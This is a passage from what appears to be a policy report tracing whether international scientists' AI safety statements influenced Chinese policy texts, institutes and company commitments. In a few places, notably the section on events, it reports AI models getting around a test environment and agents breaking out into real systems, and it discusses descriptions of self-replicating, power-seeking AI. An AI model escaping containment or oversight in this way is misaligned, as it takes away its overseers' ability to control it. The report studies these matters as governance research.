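The table gives the closest Chinese match for each of the scientists' eight requests. As in the rest of the report, grade 1 means an official has repeated the idea, 2 means a non-binding document includes it, 3 means an institution has the job of carrying it out, and 4 means it is a legal duty. Wording counts as distinctive if a drafter would be unlikely to write it without having seen the statements or something very similar.

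| Request | Closest match in China | Grade reached | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | CnAISDA's initiative; the *Qiushi* essay, which names no lines | 2 | Distinctive in the initiative, commonplace in *Qiushi* |
| Registration | Framework 1.0, for systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity | 2 (exporters have a duty to register, but no safety test) | Fairly distinctive |
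| Warning thresholds | CnAISDA's initiative, in English only | 2 | Distinctive in English; "early warning" in Chinese is commonplace |
| Independent testing | CAICT's voluntary tests; third-party checks planned under Framework 3.0 | 3, without power to demand a model | Commonplace |
| Proof of safety from developers | None in an official text | None | "Safety case" would be distinctive |
| A third of research money for safety | Global AI Governance Action Plan and CnAISDA's initiative, which ask for more money | 2, without the share | Commonplace |
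| Emergency preparedness | Xi's formula on monitoring, warning and response; TC260's emergency guide | 2 | Commonplace |
| An international body | WAICO | 3 in form, but it does not check compliance | Commonplace |

The most distinctive matches with the scientists' statements are in the least binding texts. Red lines and warning thresholds appear in almost the scientists' own words, but in a document from an association that cannot give orders to anyone. Where an institution was set up that matched a request, Chinese officials had their own reasons for it and their own vocabulary. Official adoption of the "safety case" or the one-third budget share would be hard to explain as coincidence, but no ministry or standards committee is known to have adopted either.

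Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response resembles the Venice proposal on emergencies, but such commonplace wording is weak evidence of influence. Sheehan points out that the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention" on biosafety, in the same passage as its call for AI oversight. Nine months later, Xi applied much the same disaster-management vocabulary to AI.

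"Loss of control" is also a poor marker of the statements' influence. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. Li built one from the state's Framework 2.0, covering systems that fail to operate according to people's intended goals and systems that people cannot effectively supervise and intervene in. Li used the state's text even though Fu Ying, who heads the centre, had signed three IDAIS statements. Li's examples also include terrorists who obtain knowledge of weapons through AI, which shows how broad the Chinese term can be.

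The Framework's account of AI seizing control seems to come from more than one source. It includes self-replication and power seeking, which are on the Beijing list, and self-awareness, which is not. The idea that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious is closer to the 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues. In version 2.0, TC260 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence, which resembles the "intelligence explosion" in that paper.

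The idea that AI safety is a "global public good" seems to have moved back and forth between overlapping groups of scientists and policy advisers, more than from scientists to officials. The Oxford signatories used the phrase in English in October 2023. The following July, Xue and other Chinese advisers used the idea in a narrower sense, asking governments to fund and share the products of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk. In Venice, the scientists broadened it again to cover the governance of catastrophic risks.

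### Red lines and thresholds, from Beijing to Paris and after

CnAISDA's initiative is the best case for studying influence in detail, because both its English and Chinese texts are available. CnAISDA's founders combined phrases from IDAIS's Beijing and Venice statements with phrases from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text of Xi's initiative.

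| CnAISDA, February 2025 | Earlier wording | Earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" | "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | Venice statement |
| "early warning thresholds" | "early-warning thresholds" | Venice statement |
| "despite geopolitical tensions" | The same | Venice statement |
| "evaluation, research, and standard setting" | "testing, research and standards-setting" | Venice statement |
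| "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" | "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | Beijing statement |
| Terrorists, extremists and transnational crime groups | The same list, in identical Chinese | Xi's initiative |
| "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" | The same slogan, in identical Chinese | Xi's initiative |

So many close matches in a short text are hard to explain by chance, though any single shared phrase could be a coincidence. "Despite geopolitical tensions" is a common phrase, and Singer and colleagues compare the line on evaluation, research and standards to the functions of the British institute.

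The Chinese version strengthens the case, because in two places it is closer to the IDAIS statements than CnAISDA's English text is. The Venice signatories asked for "further" scientific consensus on red lines, and the Chinese text includes that word (进一步) while the English omits it. The Chinese text also refers to the "distribution" (分发) of dangerous models, as the Beijing signatories did, where the English has "proliferation". The drafters probably consulted the statements or Chinese translations of them. Yao's and Xue's institutes hosted the launch, and both men had signed in Beijing and Venice.

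CnAISDA's founders also changed what they borrowed. The Beijing statement proposed that governments register advanced models so that they could see what existed and stop the dangerous ones. The founders kept this aim but dropped registration, and they gave the task to "the international community" instead of to each government. They left out the safety case from the Venice statement, and the Chinese version also omits the thresholds. They expressed the remaining ideas in the slogans of Xi's initiative.

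The evidence after Paris mostly involves the same circle of people. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework whose yellow and red lines essentially match the structure proposed in Venice. Brian Tse of Concordia AI and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that month. The match is weaker evidence of influence than CnAISDA's, since foreign developers also use graded thresholds.

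Any influence from the scientists' statements is much harder to trace in texts from the Party and the ministries. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan called for "uncrossable" red lines but didn't say where to draw them. Chinese officials also speak of red lines for other things, such as farmland, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of the scientists' influence. No ministry is known to have turned the five Beijing lines into prohibitions.

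### People and testimony

The people behind CnAISDA also signed the statements. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi helped build it, and Fu Ying presented it to foreign audiences. By October 2025 its website also listed Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua, who had both signed the Shanghai statement, and Zhou Bowen, who had attended the meeting.

The closest known link to the Framework is the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher there, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website that called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The regulator was evidently willing to have someone from the laboratory explain version 2.0 to the public, but Wang may have had no part in writing the Framework.

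The companies' commitments have even weaker personal links to the statements. CAICT wrote them seven months before its two signatories joined IDAIS. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was among the company heads who met the scientists in Beijing in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). 01.AI signed the Chinese commitments that December and the Seoul commitments two months later. But MiniMax signed both at the same times without any known contact with IDAIS, so the timing is weak evidence that the meeting influenced 01.AI.

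The best testimony on the Framework comes from Sheehan, who asked people involved in version 2.0 what its passages on safety meant. According to his summary in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, they said the subject was on the agenda, but "we don't know what we think about it". He thinks Chinese views changed largely because the technology developed, and then because groups inside China promoted the issue and got some attention from leaders. On this account, the scientists may have contributed to the change but were not its main cause.

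No official is known to have credited a joint statement with a policy. This is weak evidence that the statements had no influence, because Beijing prefers ideas to have Chinese roots and an official who had borrowed from IDAIS might not mention it. CAICT did summarise the Venice and Shanghai statements in its January 2026 report, so at least one state think tank had read them.

### China's own earlier texts

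China might have adopted the language of human control without any joint statements. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee issued six ethical norms, including that people should keep AI under human control at all times. Sheehan sees an echo of those norms in Xi's 2023 initiative.

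If this explanation is right, later texts should keep the older Chinese vocabulary, including its peculiarities. The Framework keeps the older language on self-awareness, and Xi keeps it on human control. But the older texts don't account for CnAISDA's thresholds, and "controllable" is a weaker precedent than it looks because it has an older political sense.

This explanation weakens the case that the statements influenced policy more than the case that the scientists did. Fu and Xue had both worked on Chinese AI principles before they signed any IDAIS statement. They may have carried their own ideas into the joint statements and then back into Chinese policy.

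### Foreign institutes and a seat abroad

Bletchley gave China a reason, absent from the first IDAIS statement, to create a safety institute: other governments were building institutes and planning to work together through them. In November 2024, three months before CnAISDA appeared, Fu Ying's centre, Tsinghua CISS, was studying the network of institutes in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a briefing on the network's first meeting. If China was mainly copying foreign governments, its institute should resemble the newest ones abroad and appear in time for the next summit. CnAISDA has the coalition structure of the Canadian and French institutes, and it was launched in Paris in time for the summit there.

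The signatories' involvement is the most likely reason that CnAISDA's founders wrote about red lines and existential risk. France and India had just announced institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might escape control, and a Chinese body created only to follow the trend would probably have left this out too.

A slightly different explanation is that the Chinese state wanted a place in international discussions of AI. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about exclusion from international rule-making, and that signing the Bletchley Declaration kept China involved without imposing any new requirements. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave American proposals to discuss AI safety "the cold shoulder", but changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers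 to lead and that it had little to lose by talking.

The Geneva talks of May 2024 also support this explanation. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) recounts that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Senior Chinese officials had reportedly greeted the Beijing red lines with enthusiasm two months earlier, but any such enthusiasm had little visible effect on whom China sent to Geneva.

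If officials mainly wanted a place in global discussions, we would expect them to make their strongest promises abroad, in English, and in ways that require little of them. CnAISDA fits this very well, and even has thresholds that appear only in its English text. The Framework fits badly, because TC260 launches it at a domestic cybersecurity event and Chinese standards bodies use it. The *Qiushi* essay also fits badly, since the Party's theory journal is an unlikely place for a message meant to please foreigners.

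### The Party's security doctrine

The Party may instead care about loss of control for its own reasons. Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans debate safety against speed, while China mainly debates control against speed. Chinese leaders ask whether the spread of AI weakens the Party's command of information, data and social order. The scientists who worry about frontier risks appear to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries.

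Lee's best evidence is the September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use faked recordings and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could trigger unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring, and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

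Security doctrine and fear of rogue AI can still lead to the same policy. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. Gewirtz adds that Xi's leadership is unusually inclined to plan for the worst case. Such a leadership might worry about uncontrollable AI even if no Chinese scientist had mentioned it.

This explanation best accounts for which ideas became law. If it is right, the Party would accept warnings that justify more state power and act first where AI threatens information or social order. It wrote binding rules on content, AI companions and technology exports, but none requiring safety cases or international audits. The CAC's joint May 2026 guidelines on AI agents follow the same pattern. According to The Straits Times, they list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, and call on developers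 to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

Confidence in the state can also make the scientists' warnings seem less urgent. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. On this view, the authorities could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. This assumes they would notice in time and that the system would not have copied itself abroad. The IDAIS scientists doubt both assumptions, but they have evidently not persuaded everyone. Lee also reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 as "fearmongering".

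### Events

The last rival explanation is that officials reacted to the AI systems themselves. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, increased Beijing's enthusiasm for AI, and the company's founder soon met Xi. Singer and colleagues point out that R1 also meant a catastrophic capability could now appear first in a Chinese laboratory. Sheehan and Singer link version 2.0 of the Framework to the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

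Anthropic's Mythos model had a more direct effect in 2026. Sheehan said in May that it had unsettled the debate, but that accounts of Beijing's reaction differed. Some officials reportedly treated it as another cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk. By September, Chen was calling Mythos a threat to China's critical infrastructure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the British institute's test environment in August, so the problem was no longer limited to American models. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, writes that incidents of this kind intensified the debate over AI's dangers.

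If events drove policy, official texts should change soon after an incident and describe something like it. Version 3.0 of the Framework fits this pattern better than any other Chinese text. Two months after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and entered real systems, it described models doing the same. Neither the older Chinese principles nor the wish for a role in international AI governance would lead one to expect such detail.

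Events also complicate the comparison with the scientists, because the scientists reacted to them too. Anthropic began briefing officials on Mythos at about the time of the London meeting, which Tsinghua AIR dates to 17–19 April. When Chinese officials later spoke of attacks by non-state actors, they may have been responding to the same evidence as the scientists. But these incidents cannot explain version 1.0, which described a self-copying, power-seeking AI almost two years before they happened.

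### Do the scientists speak because the state wants them to?

Influence could also run from the state to the scientists. State-backed institutions have supported the dialogues from early on. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partner in 2025, and Tsinghua IIIS publicised the London statement. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* called the presence of Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting a signal of "tacit official endorsement".

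The scientists are probably not just repeating what officials want to hear. The international audits they proposed in Beijing and the delays to open-weight models they proposed in London would both have constrained China. Yao had also raised safety in public talks since about 2020, well before the leadership showed much interest.

A weaker version is harder to dismiss. The state may tolerate many opinions and give platforms to people whose opinions are useful at the time. If so, the same official openness would have led to both the joint statements and the milder official texts, making the statements look more influential than they were. The London statement's narrower requests might suggest that its signatories had adjusted to what governments would accept, though they gave a different reason.

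### How much influence in each case?

The statements probably had little direct effect on the Framework. TC260 had listed most of the same dangers before the Beijing meeting, the Framework's description of self-aware AI has Chinese precedents, and the new material in version 3.0 follows the incidents of 2026. The scientists may have helped make extreme risks respectable enough to include in version 1.0, and registration above a capability threshold is close to what they had asked for. Zhou Bowen's standards group could give them a larger role in future, but it did not exist when TC260 wrote the first two versions.

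CnAISDA is the only clear case of the scientists' influence. The signatories helped build it, and its founding text borrows from two of their statements. It took the form of an institute because other countries already had them, and the government agreed to it because it wanted a seat in international discussions. Without the signatories, China might well have created a similar body in 2025, but the founding text would probably have included less about existential risk.

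The Seoul text is enough to explain the companies' commitments. CAICT's drafters used language from it but left out the thresholds, the part closest to what the scientists had requested. If the joint statements had any effect, it was to make companies and officials more willing to sign something. The commitments are still good evidence for Singer and colleagues' broader claim that foreign safety ideas can spread in China without a treaty, since CAICT adapted a foreign text to Chinese needs.

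The case for influence is weakest for the leaders' speeches. Xi's 2023 initiative came before the first IDAIS statement, and his later formula on monitoring and warning was standard official language. Singer and colleagues thought the April 2025 Politburo session might show the influence of CnAISDA's founders, but Zheng Nanning, who had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements, gave the lecture. In January 2025 one of China's seven top leaders warned against unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Concordia AI. The scientists share that worry, but the warning also suited a country that was trying to catch up. By the time Xi named loss of control in 2026, TC260 had been using the idea for almost two years, so his advisers could have taken it more easily from a Chinese official source than from a joint statement.
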